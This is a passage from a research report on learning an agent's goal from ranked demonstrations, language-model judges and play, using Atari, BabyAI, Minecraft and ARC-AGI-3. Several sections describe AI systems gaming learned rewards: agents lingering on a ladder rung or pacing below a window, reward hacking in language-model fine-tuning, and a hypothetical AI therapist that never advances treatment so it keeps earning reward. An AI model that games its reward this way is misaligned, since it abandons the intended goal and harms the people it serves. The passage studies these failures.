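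| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Accuracy of people's choices | T-REX, ranked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

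With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. With people's rankings, it beat the best demonstration in five. Each score is the best of three training runs, so the results slightly overstate how well the method performs.

The largest gain, in Q\*bert, is the least convincing evidence that the reward model inferred the game's goal. The learned reward matched the true score poorly on games that scored higher than the demonstrations. The agent had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the reward model came to give higher reward to long games that neither side won decisively.

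The results for Breakout and Space Invaders are more persuasive, because Brown and colleagues looked at which screens the reward model rated highest and lowest. In Breakout, the highest-rated screen had many bricks missing and the ball heading for another, while the lowest-rated had an intact wall. In Space Invaders, the highest-rated screen had no aliens left, although no demonstration had reached that point. The reward model had extended a trend in the examples to a state better than any of them. A learner that only recognises states similar to its examples would struggle to do this.

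Brown and colleagues also used games played by human novices from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, ranked by score. This is close to the test that P. proposed, except that T-REX also received the ranking. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Ms. Pac-Man and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers note that these two games, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze and balance several objectives.

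The agent may not even need a ranking if it can watch somebody learn. In simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by when the learner produced them and assumed that later attempts were better. In most cases, the results were comparable to those with the true ranking. They didn't try this on Atari, but a beginner's first twelve games of Breakout would provide the same kind of evidence.

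### Where the work has gone since

Researchers are still trying to learn from imperfect players, which the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes as a central concern. D-REX, a successor to T-REX, produces its own ranking of games. As *SPLASH!* (2025) explains, it imitates the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the imitator's moves, and ranks the noisier games lower. This saves human effort but relies on noise making play worse, which *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues may not hold in more complex tasks.

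*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) raises a more basic objection by proving that a good fit to a ranking doesn't guarantee a good goal. It constructs a one-step problem and a finite set of ranked examples for which every reward function that best fits T-REX's objective rates the truly best move well below another. The same holds for D-REX, which fits its reward in the same way. The counterexample doesn't show how often this happens in games.

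*Imitating the Imperfect* also criticises both methods for training agents on a fixed reward, which can be wrong in states the demonstrations never reached. Its own method keeps updating the scoring model with data from the agent's practice, much as Ibarz and colleagues did with new labels.

Comparisons have become far more important outside games. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how developers use them to fine-tune large language models. People choose the better of two answers, and developers train a reward model on these choices, usually with the same formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes reward hacking and overoptimisation in its chapter on this technique, so the problem that appeared with frozen reward models on Atari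 remains a concern. The chapter also covers newer methods that train the language model directly on the preferences. Without a separate reward model, it is harder to examine a system's inferred goal separately from its behaviour.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human judge with a pretrained model that handles images and text. This model judges the behaviour of a simulated robot arm, and a reward model learns from its judgements. The same approach could greatly reduce the human effort needed for comparisons on Atari. But the pretrained model may have already learned that Breakout players are supposed to break bricks, in which case the agent's score would partly measure what that model learned about the game in pretraining.

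## Can language models work out the goal from a description, or from play alone?

A pretrained model can turn a written goal into a reward without any human labels. The experimenter writes "clear all the bricks", and the model scores how well each screen matches the sentence. This takes little human effort, but the sentence already states most of the goal, and the model may have learned the rest from text about the game. Other experiments give the agent no description, examples or score, so it has to discover the goal by playing.

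### Scoring screens against a sentence

The simplest method uses a model such as CLIP, which converts both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers and gives a picture and its caption similar lists. The reward for a screen is the cosine similarity between the screen's list x and the sentence's list y:

similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

Here |x| is the square root of x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ², and |y| is calculated the same way from y. Real lists have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how the formula works. If the sentence's list is (4, 3), a screen with the list (3, 4) scores 24 / 25 = 0.96, and a screen with the list (3, −4) scores 0.

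The similarity can be high for the wrong reason. A screen full of bricks might match "clear all the bricks" better than an empty one because it has bricks in it. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the better of two screens got the higher score, with 100 comparisons for each of ten tasks. The tasks came from simulated control, robotics and Minecraft, and none were Atari games. CLIP's accuracy ranged from 67% down to 7% for opening a drawer, where it nearly always gave the worse screen the higher score.

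Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, are often better judges. In the same comparisons, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 70% to 91% of the time, although several smaller models did little better than chance. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, cite a 2025 study by Klissarov and colleagues that supports this. It found that similarity scores matched the true tasks poorly and that training a reward model on an AI model's preferences worked best.

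VLM-AR3L replaces the people in Christiano and colleagues' method with a vision-language model. The model compares two screens from the agent's play and picks the one closer to the written goal. A reward model then learns from these choices, as in the original method.

The reward has two parts. The absolute part scores the current screen by itself. The relative part compares it with a screen from a few steps earlier and gives +1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear setback and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues added the relative part because some goals don't allow a single ranking of states from worse to better. In a small test, the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring, where no position is better than the others. An agent with the absolute reward failed, while one with the relative reward learned the task.

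Breakout has a similar problem, because a second wall appears once the player clears the first. A model that compares screens would probably rate a nearly cleared first wall above a full second one. An agent that collects the absolute reward at every step could then earn the most by leaving the last brick unbroken. With the relative reward, it would lose a point when the new wall appeared and then gain points as it broke the new bricks.

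VLM-AR3L and an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which uses only the absolute reward, both succeeded every time on the six simpler tasks, but their success rates differed on the Minecraft tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs, with five test episodes at each run's best point.

| Task | CLIP similarity | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 59% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
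| Milk a cow | 37% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 40% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 2% | 29% | 52% | 58% |

An agent also learned to milk a cow more easily from an inferred reward than from one that people wrote. But these experiments test whether a model can recognise progress towards a goal that somebody has put into words, not whether it can work out an unstated one.

Mistakes by the vision-language model become part of the goal that the agent pursues. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by using the learned scores as a potential, which gives the agent a bonus that cancels out over a whole game. Wrong comparisons then slow the agent's learning without changing which policy is best, so a small model is good enough. However, the agent also needs the true reward, so the method can't be used when the goal is hidden.

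### Matching imagined play to a request

Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, translate an agent's imagined play into English. Their method, Somniloquy, adds a translator to Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model. The world model compresses what the agent observes into lists of numbers and predicts how those lists will change after each move, so the agent can practise without playing the real game. The translator turns a sequence of these predictions into English.

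The agent gets a reward of 1 at the first imagined state where the translation contains the requested phrase, and 0 everywhere else. Barker and Leonetti also tried rewarding the last imagined state, but that slowed learning because it gave credit to moves the agent made after it had succeeded.

They tested the method in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent moves among coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. The world model learned from 50,000 steps of random movement, without any reward. They then froze it and trained four policies inside it, one for each request, such as going to the red key. After 100 updates, every policy succeeded in all its tests in the real grid, as did policies trained with access to the true goal. But policies trained with the badly placed reward also reached 100% by then, so the task was too easy to reveal much about the reward's quality.

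The translator learned from a narrator, a program the researchers wrote that used the true positions of the objects to write a sentence about what the agent had done. The sentence said which object the agent had gone to, using the same words as the requests. For Breakout, somebody would have to write a narrator that reports broken bricks, which means first deciding that broken bricks might matter. A request about anything the narrator leaves out would never earn a reward. Dreamer has played Atari games, but Barker and Leonetti didn't try Somniloquy on any.

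### Writing the reward as a program

A language model can also write a short program that takes a state and returns a number. For example, a program for Breakout could use the object lists from OCAtari to count the missing bricks. A person can read such a program and see which goal the system has inferred, which is much harder with a neural network.

Earlier systems of this kind started from a description of the task or used the true reward to improve the program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses neither. Its language model receives recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, and writes several candidate programs that should score the expert's states higher than the random agent's. The model can also mark which of the expert's states complete the task, and the expert's other states then count as bad examples.

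An evolutionary search then revises the programs, and is more likely to pick those that better separate good states from bad ones. For each program picked, the language model sees the code and some states the program scored incorrectly, then writes a new version. The search keeps the best programs and repeats. In some experiments, an agent then trained on the best program, and its play supplied new examples of bad states for the next round.

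The BabyAI experiments come close to the test this report describes. A BabyAI episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each expert recording as a good example. GRACE had to infer each goal from eight of these successful states and eight recordings of random play. It received each state as a grid of numbers for the objects' types and colours, plus a picture the language model could consult. The table gives success rates for agents trained on the true reward, on GRACE's reward, and with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

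| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Place an object between others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Open the matching door (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Sapora and colleagues invented the tasks marked "new" because the language model might have seen the public BabyAI tasks in training. We can learn little from the placing task, since even an agent trained on the true reward nearly always failed. On the matching-door task, an agent trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward, although GRACE's reward had done as well as the true one on the familiar tasks. We would expect this if familiarity had helped, but with only one task, we can't rule out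 that the new goal was just harder.

In a test on held-out states from all 20 BabyAI tasks, GRACE's programs also scored every successful state above every state from random play. Passing this test evidently wasn't enough for the matching-door task. Random play seldom gets close to success, so a program could pass and still reward near misses or give an agent too little guidance along the way. GRACE can add the trained agent's own states as bad examples, but Sapora and colleagues didn't do this in BabyAI.

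They did so ten times for each of four simulated walking robots. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, agents earned 77% to 97% as much as agents trained on the true reward. GRACE also learned rewards for three clock tasks on an Android phone, using 8 to 12 demonstrations for each. It was not tested on Atari, and its developers say it works poorly on states with very many numbers, such as pixels.

### When the model already knows the game

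A model is much more likely to have seen the answer in training with Atari than with BabyAI. Manuals, walkthroughs and research papers explain Breakout, so a model that answers "break the bricks" after seeing fifty good screens may have recognised the game instead of working out the goal from the examples. Leaving out the game's name doesn't help, because the model can still recognise the game from the screen.

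A simple control is to ask the same model for the goal without showing it the good screens. If it does equally well, the screens didn't help. A stronger test would be the altered Breakout described earlier, in which breaking bricks loses points. In an unfamiliar game, the model can't recall the goal, but it can still use the general expectations that Dubey and colleagues found in human players, such as the idea that keys open doors.

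*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models play 20 Atari games when the prompt states the objective and explains the buttons, so the models don't have to infer the goal. The prompt also includes clips of recent play and up to three earlier clips in which the model scored or lost a life, and a line of text reports each gain or loss. Each run covers 30 seconds of play, and the game pauses while the model chooses its next one to ten moves.

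Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest among the language models. However, Fu and colleagues also tested reinforcement-learning agents trained on individual games. These agents covered 16 of the 20 games and came first in 14. In Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in 30 seconds.

To find out what went wrong, Fu and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine 300 turns by three of the models. It found clear mistakes in 106. The table shows how it classified them.

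| Kind of mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| Misjudging how something was moving or would move | 41 |
| Choosing or carrying out moves badly | 27 |
| Misjudging where things were relative to each other | 19 |
| Missing or misidentifying an object | 15 |
| Failing to explore | 3 |
| Misunderstanding the task or rules | 1 |

The judge can also be wrong, and it looked at only five turns per game for each model. But nearly all the models' mistakes concern the "How?", as expected when the prompt supplies the "What?". If the experimenter hid the goal from these models, their stated guesses about it would be better evidence of what they had inferred than their scores.

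Fu and colleagues removed the text announcing points and lost lives in four games. The change made no significant difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in two of the games, partly because in Breakout it sometimes failed to detect that it had to serve a new ball. The prompt still stated the objective and included clips chosen because something had just earned points, so the experiment did not test whether either model could work out a hidden goal.

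Stating a goal doesn't always have the intended effect. In the shooting game Phoenix, Fu and colleagues added a warning that avoiding bombs was the top priority. They sorted 100 samples of each model's written reasoning by what the model was trying to do. With the warning, the number of survival-focused samples rose from 19 to 25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 34 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Games that nobody explains

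ARC-AGI-3 removes the description as well. It is a set of small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few buttons and sometimes click, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, which share basic rules and add new complications. People can complete all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and released it in March 2026.

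The scoring depends on speed as well as success. If a first-time human player needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's credit for it is

credit = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that takes 80 actions where a person took 40 gets 0.25 credit. It gets no credit for an unfinished level, later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. An agent could therefore work out every goal but score only 30% because it took nearly twice as many actions as a person.

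The Foundation keeps some games private so that developers can't tune their systems to them. The April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score on these games at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, its *Claude Opus 5* page reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

The September page also reported 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The two scores differ because they were produced with different harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and whose scores the Foundation treats as comparable. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

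Memory can matter this much because the agent learns the rules from its own past moves. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensing its older history raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3.

Later results on the 25 public games show the same effect. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol pictures of the grid instead of rows of numbers, and its score rose from 13.33 to 47.32. More time, a continuous conversation and two files for notes raised it to 70.05. When the model could also look back at any earlier frame and zoom in on it, the score reached 94.10, and letting it read exact pixel colours raised the score to 99.00. None of these changes added a description of the goals, so much of the model's earlier trouble must have come from seeing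 and remembering.

With the full harness, Claude Opus 5 scored a perfect 100.00 and used 57% fewer actions than first-time human players. This score isn't comparable with its 30.16%, because both the games and the harness differ. With the official set-up, it scored 40.68 on the public games. Developers can also improve a harness by testing it repeatedly on the public games, so the hidden goals can influence its design even if the model never sees them.

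### How Twin tests a guess about the goal

Twin makes guessing a goal unusually easy to follow because it writes each guess as code. For each game, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a coding agent, writes two functions. One predicts the next grid from the current grid and a move, and the other determines from a grid whether the level is won. Together they form a simulator of the game, the "twin", where the agent can try moves without making them in the real game.

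Twin first gets the rules right. It logs every real move and its result, and the harness blocks further moves until the simulator reproduces the whole log. When a prediction is wrong, the agent revises the simulator's code. The rules are easier to learn than the goal because every move provides evidence about them, while evidence of what winning looks like comes only when a level ends.

At the start, the goal function rejects every grid, so Twin has no target. The harness therefore searches the simulator up to 14 moves ahead for states that show signs of progress, favouring those where a colour has disappeared, a new one has appeared, one small region has changed, or much of the screen has changed at once. If it finds none, it takes the state that differs most from the starting state. The agent then writes a goal function that describes what is special about the top candidate.

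Before spending any real moves, Twin checks the function against the log. The game replaces the winning grid as soon as a level ends, so every logged grid is known not to be a win, and a goal function that accepts one of them must be wrong. If the function passes, Twin plans the shortest route to the candidate and follows it one move at a time. This can end in three ways:

- The level ends, which confirms the guess.
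- Twin reaches the exact state it planned for and the level continues, so it rules that state out for good and tries the next candidate.
- The game departs from the simulator's prediction on the way. Twin then fixes the rules and keeps the guess, since it hasn't tested it yet.

This resembles the ideal reasoner with its list of hypotheses, except that Twin chooses its own evidence. The reasoner had to wait for an example that distinguished "no bricks left" from "at most two bricks left", whereas an agent like Twin could leave two bricks and see whether the level ended.

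An agent can complete a level and still infer the wrong goal. In one game, the player recolours tiles to match a pattern shown on a card. After Twin completed the first level, its goal function described only how that finished board looked, and it wrongly accepted the next level's unsolved board. The agent then rewrote the function as a rule about how the tiles must relate to the card. One example of success had been consistent with more than one goal, as a single goal image is in Breakout.

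Twin completed 179 of the 183 levels in the public games and scored 93.3. The same coding agent without Twin's simulator, checks and planning completed 148 levels and scored 61.1. Skoutnev and colleagues report that Twin's first guess at the goal, made before it received any reward, was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed (87%).

That figure may make inferring a goal from scratch look easier than it is. Twin keeps its code and log from one level to the next, and the levels of a game share their basic rules, so on every level after the first it already has a confirmed goal to work from. Only 25 of the 179 levels were first levels, and the total combines their results with the rest. In the extreme case that all 23 wrong first guesses were on first levels, Twin would have guessed right on only two of the 25. The success rate on first levels alone would better measure how well Twin infers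 a goal that nobody has indicated.

Twin's guesses also rely on knowledge of how people design games. Skoutnev and colleagues report that the public games came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, so that data couldn't have described them. But it did describe plenty of other games in which the player collects things, matches patterns or reaches an exit. A game that didn't follow those conventions would be a harder test.

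### What the completion signal gives away

Twin can recover from wrong guesses because the game signals a win immediately and without error. If Twin reaches a state and the level doesn't end, that state can be ruled out. A person's silence is more ambiguous, since they may be satisfied or may not have noticed yet that something is wrong. People also care about many things to different degrees, whereas each level has one condition for winning, which a grid either meets or doesn't.

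Testing a guess also usually takes few actions in these games. Twin did badly in a game where it took many, because a hidden countdown meant that it had to test each guess about the right order of moves in the real game. It spent 647 actions on the fourth level without completing it and scored 32.7 on the game, while the same coding agent without Twin's additions scored 44.8. A system that learned somebody's wishes by acting on one guess after another could do much more harm, because it might do something the person couldn't undo.

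In the Atari test, a completion signal would count as a leak of the true reward. An experimenter could adapt ARC-AGI-3 by hiding its completion signal, giving the agent a few winning grids from the early levels, and letting it declare when it thinks it has completed a later level. The agent would have to infer the goal from examples of good states, in a game it couldn't have read about, and the experimenter could still grade the agent exactly.

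## Why can an agent that scores well have learned the wrong goal?

In the tile game described earlier, Twin won the first level with a goal function that failed on the second. A high score is good evidence of the right goal only if an agent with a different goal would have scored lower. In the game used for training, an agent with a different goal would often score just as high. It may treat a step towards success as success, or rely on something that happened to accompany success throughout training.

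### Mistaking the means for the end

When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models, the learned reward rose in three games while the true score collapsed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two of these games to illustrate the general problem of treating means as ends. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the player has to catch a suspect hiding at a window, but the agent walked left and right below the window, collecting learned reward without scoring points.

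In both games, the reward model rewarded states that are usually followed by points. It had learned something close to the value of those states, and the agent then received that value as reward at every step.

A small calculation shows why this is so harmful. Suppose that taking the key earns 1 point and ends the game, and that the top rung is one step away from it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rung has a value of 0.9, although its true reward is 0. Now suppose the reward model gives the agent 0.9 for every step on the rung. If the agent spends one step there and then takes the key, it collects 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. If it stays on the rung forever, it collects

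0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

Staying is worth five times as much as finishing, and it would still be worth more if the credit for the rung were far smaller. With a credit of c per step, staying is worth 10c and finishing is worth c + 0.9, so the agent does better to stay whenever c is above 0.1.

In Breakout, an agent that makes this mistake about having the ball above the wall could still score very well until only a few bricks are left.

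### When a slight mixture is enough

Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward and value if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is above 0 and at most 1. They study this mixture in an invented world with three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where it gets a reward of −1 per step and can stay indefinitely, and then to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. They grade policies by their average reward per step, without discounting.

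If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full trip lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. An agent maximizing the learned reward would stay in that state, because staying earns 5 per step in learned reward and making full trips earns about 1.03. Its true reward would then be −1 per step, the worst any policy can achieve. Any learned reward above about 1 for the intermediate state, only 1% of the reward at the goal, would have the same effect.

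Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The example depends on two properties of the world:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The ladder fits both, since taking the key leads to the end of the game and the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely. The proof covers only the three-state world, but the researchers expect similar failures in more complex environments and leave a general theorem to future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture.

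Marklund and colleagues trace the mixture of reward and value to how people compare clips. If a person judges a clip by the reward in it plus the value of its final state, they will prefer a clip that ends at the top of the ladder to one that ends at the bottom, even though neither contains any points. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that the person counts only the reward inside the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the person also counts the final state's value, this method learns the value function plus a constant, provided that the comparisons are between single moves from the same state, that together they link all the states, and that data is unlimited. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

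The result depends on that account of how people choose, but they might instead, for example, judge a move by how much worse it is than the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues showing that a reward that matches such judgements exactly leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice, the learned reward only approximates these judgements, and Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on an approximation did poorly.

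The Atari cases are also weaker evidence about people than they seem, because a program made most of the comparisons in those experiments, and a program has no expectations about what comes after a clip. The whole-clip labels described earlier may be enough to explain the credit for the ladder. The Private Eye agent also sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate error, in which the reward model gives credit for almost catching the suspect.

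The same problem could arise outside games, for example with an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then gradually extend the time. If the system learned its reward from choices between therapy transcripts, it might learn to treat the one-minute exercise as rewarding in itself. Because a cured patient would stop coming and the reward would end, the system might repeat the short exercise and never move on to longer ones.

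The two properties help in choosing a game for a test based on good states. Many sets of good screens will include states that have high value but no reward, like the top of the ladder, and an agent may wrongly infer that these states are rewarding. If it can linger in them without scoring, as in Montezuma's Revenge, the mistake will show in its score. In Breakout, the score may not show the mistake, so the experimenter would need to examine the inferred reward itself.

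### Looking at the wrong paddle

A different mistake arises when two things always go together in training. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The opponent is a simple program that moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so the position of its paddle is a guide to where the ball is. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to place their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

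The shortcut works very well in ordinary play, so the score doesn't reveal it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out that a common diagnostic tool, a map of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, didn't reveal it either. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would suggest to most observers that the agent was following the ball. The earlier work exposed the shortcut by showing that the agents' scores fell when the opponent was hidden or moved differently.

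Delfosse and colleagues extended this approach to many games. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory during play and offers more than 200 variations. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball still behaves normally, so a player who watches it should have no extra difficulty.

They took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on the altered ones. They also tested more than 120 people, who practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more, and then played the altered version for 15. The table gives scores before and after the change for three standard learning algorithms and for people.

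| Game and change | PPO | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop | 31 → 8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

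In 15 games with one change each, people scored higher on the altered version in 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the three algorithms in the table, lost more than half its score in 10. The comparison with people is imperfect because everyone played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. In Pong, people were also so weak to begin with that the agents only fell to roughly their level. The agents' large drop is still striking because most of the changes should make the games easier.

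The form of the state description made a large difference in Pong. One agent saw the objects as separate image layers, and its score fell only from 19 to 17. Another received the objects' positions and types as a list of numbers, and its score fell from 19 to −20. Object lists help an agent find the ball, but they make the opponent's paddle just as easy to find.

### A wrong goal or a brittle skill?

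*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* describes the Pong shortcut as goal misalignment, meaning that the agent pursues a side-goal that matched the intended goal during training. The scores don't establish this. An agent whose goal is to stay level with the other paddle would lose when that paddle freezes, but so would an agent that aims to return the ball and judges the ball's height from the wrong object. The second agent has the right goal but a brittle skill, which a better way of locating the ball would fix.

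*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts it as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if the agent competently reaches the wrong place. To detect a wrong goal, the experimenter therefore needs a situation in which the agent can achieve either the intended goal or the wrong one, but not both. The experimenter can test for a brittle skill by changing a cue but not the goal, then checking whether the agent recovers after some practice with the same reward.

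By this criterion, PPO's failure in Breakout with a red paddle and ball shows a brittle skill. Its score fell to 4, close to random play, and an agent that misses nearly every ball isn't competently pursuing anything. When Delfosse and colleagues turned all the bricks red instead, the same kind of agent scored 413, slightly more than before, so the failure probably came from trouble seeing the red paddle and ball. The frozen opponent in Pong is probably a similar case, although the evidence is less clear.

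Kangaroo is harder to classify. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her child. Delfosse and colleagues say that the agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the child, and they regard this as a misaligned goal. But punching earns points, so the agents may have learned the behavior that the score rewards. When there were no monkeys, the agents scored about zero, so they also failed to collect fruit or reach the child. They may not have been trying to do either, or they may never have learned how.

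If the agent has an inferred reward, the experimenter can more directly tell whether it has learned the wrong goal or is playing badly. In Pong, the experimenter could show the reward model a screen where the paddles are level and the ball has gone past the agent. A high reward would indicate a wrong goal. If the reward is low but the agent still puts its paddle in the wrong place, the problem is how it plays. The Pong agents in these studies trained on the true score, so they had no inferred reward to examine.

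### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun provides clearer evidence that an agent can learn the wrong goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this platform game to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin, and touching an obstacle kills the character.

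*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that were trained on such levels and then tested on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They still dealt with the obstacles, so they had kept their skill but were using it to pursue the wrong goal.

These agents received the true reward throughout training. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" always produced the same reward, so no amount of training on those levels could distinguish the two goals. Which goal an agent learned depended on its own tendencies, and running right is easy to learn because it doesn't require finding the coin.

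In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper by the company Aligned AI, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the simple program for comparison, an experimenter might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin in most levels.

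More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper with a similar title, repeated the experiment with different ranges of coin positions. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to pursue it wherever it appeared in testing. This suggests that modest variation among examples of good states can remove a large ambiguity about the goal. But the experimenter has to know which coincidence in the training data to remove. It is obvious in CoinRun, but few people would have thought of the opponent's paddle in Pong.

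Aligned AI claims to have solved goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun with a method that doesn't rely on the experimenter noticing the coincidence. Its algorithm, ACE, explores unrewarded levels with the coin in random places and uses them to find different reward functions that fit the original training equally well. The agent can then pursue both goals to be safe, or show a person one screen for each goal and ask which is right.

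The company reports that the agent that pursued both goals doubled the standard agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points over the simple program, and that the agent that asked a question more than quadrupled it. That would put the agent that asked a question at about 70% or above. This is a substantial improvement, but we would need to compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins to tell how close it comes to a solution. One question was enough because there were only two goals to choose between, but a set of screens from a richer game could fit many goals.

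### Measuring which feature an agent pursues

CoinRun shows which of two goals an agent adopts, but not how strongly it prefers that goal or why. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such preferences in a maze where each object has a colour and a shape. An agent might train to reach a red cross, then face a maze containing both a blue cross and a red ring. Its choice indicates whether it learned to pursue crosses or red things.

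The mazes were 8-by-8 grids, and the agents saw them as images. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. In the main analysis, the researchers tested 108 agents on every pair drawn from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that never appeared in training. Each agent played 100 mazes per pair.

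Brown and Young summarised an agent's choices by giving each object a score similar to a chess rating, where a larger gap between two scores meant a more reliable preference. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the rest. So the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects like these. This consistency also makes a brittle skill a less likely explanation, since a merely confused agent would probably choose more erratically.

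Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. An agent that trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal, even if the second goal didn't share them.

The researchers explain these patterns with a simple model. Each object has a value that depends on its colour and shape, and each stage of training raises the goal's value to a target. Other objects gain value according to how similar they are to the goal. When training contains no other objects, their equations imply that

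rise in an object's value = (target − goal's old value) × similarity of object to goal / similarity of goal to itself

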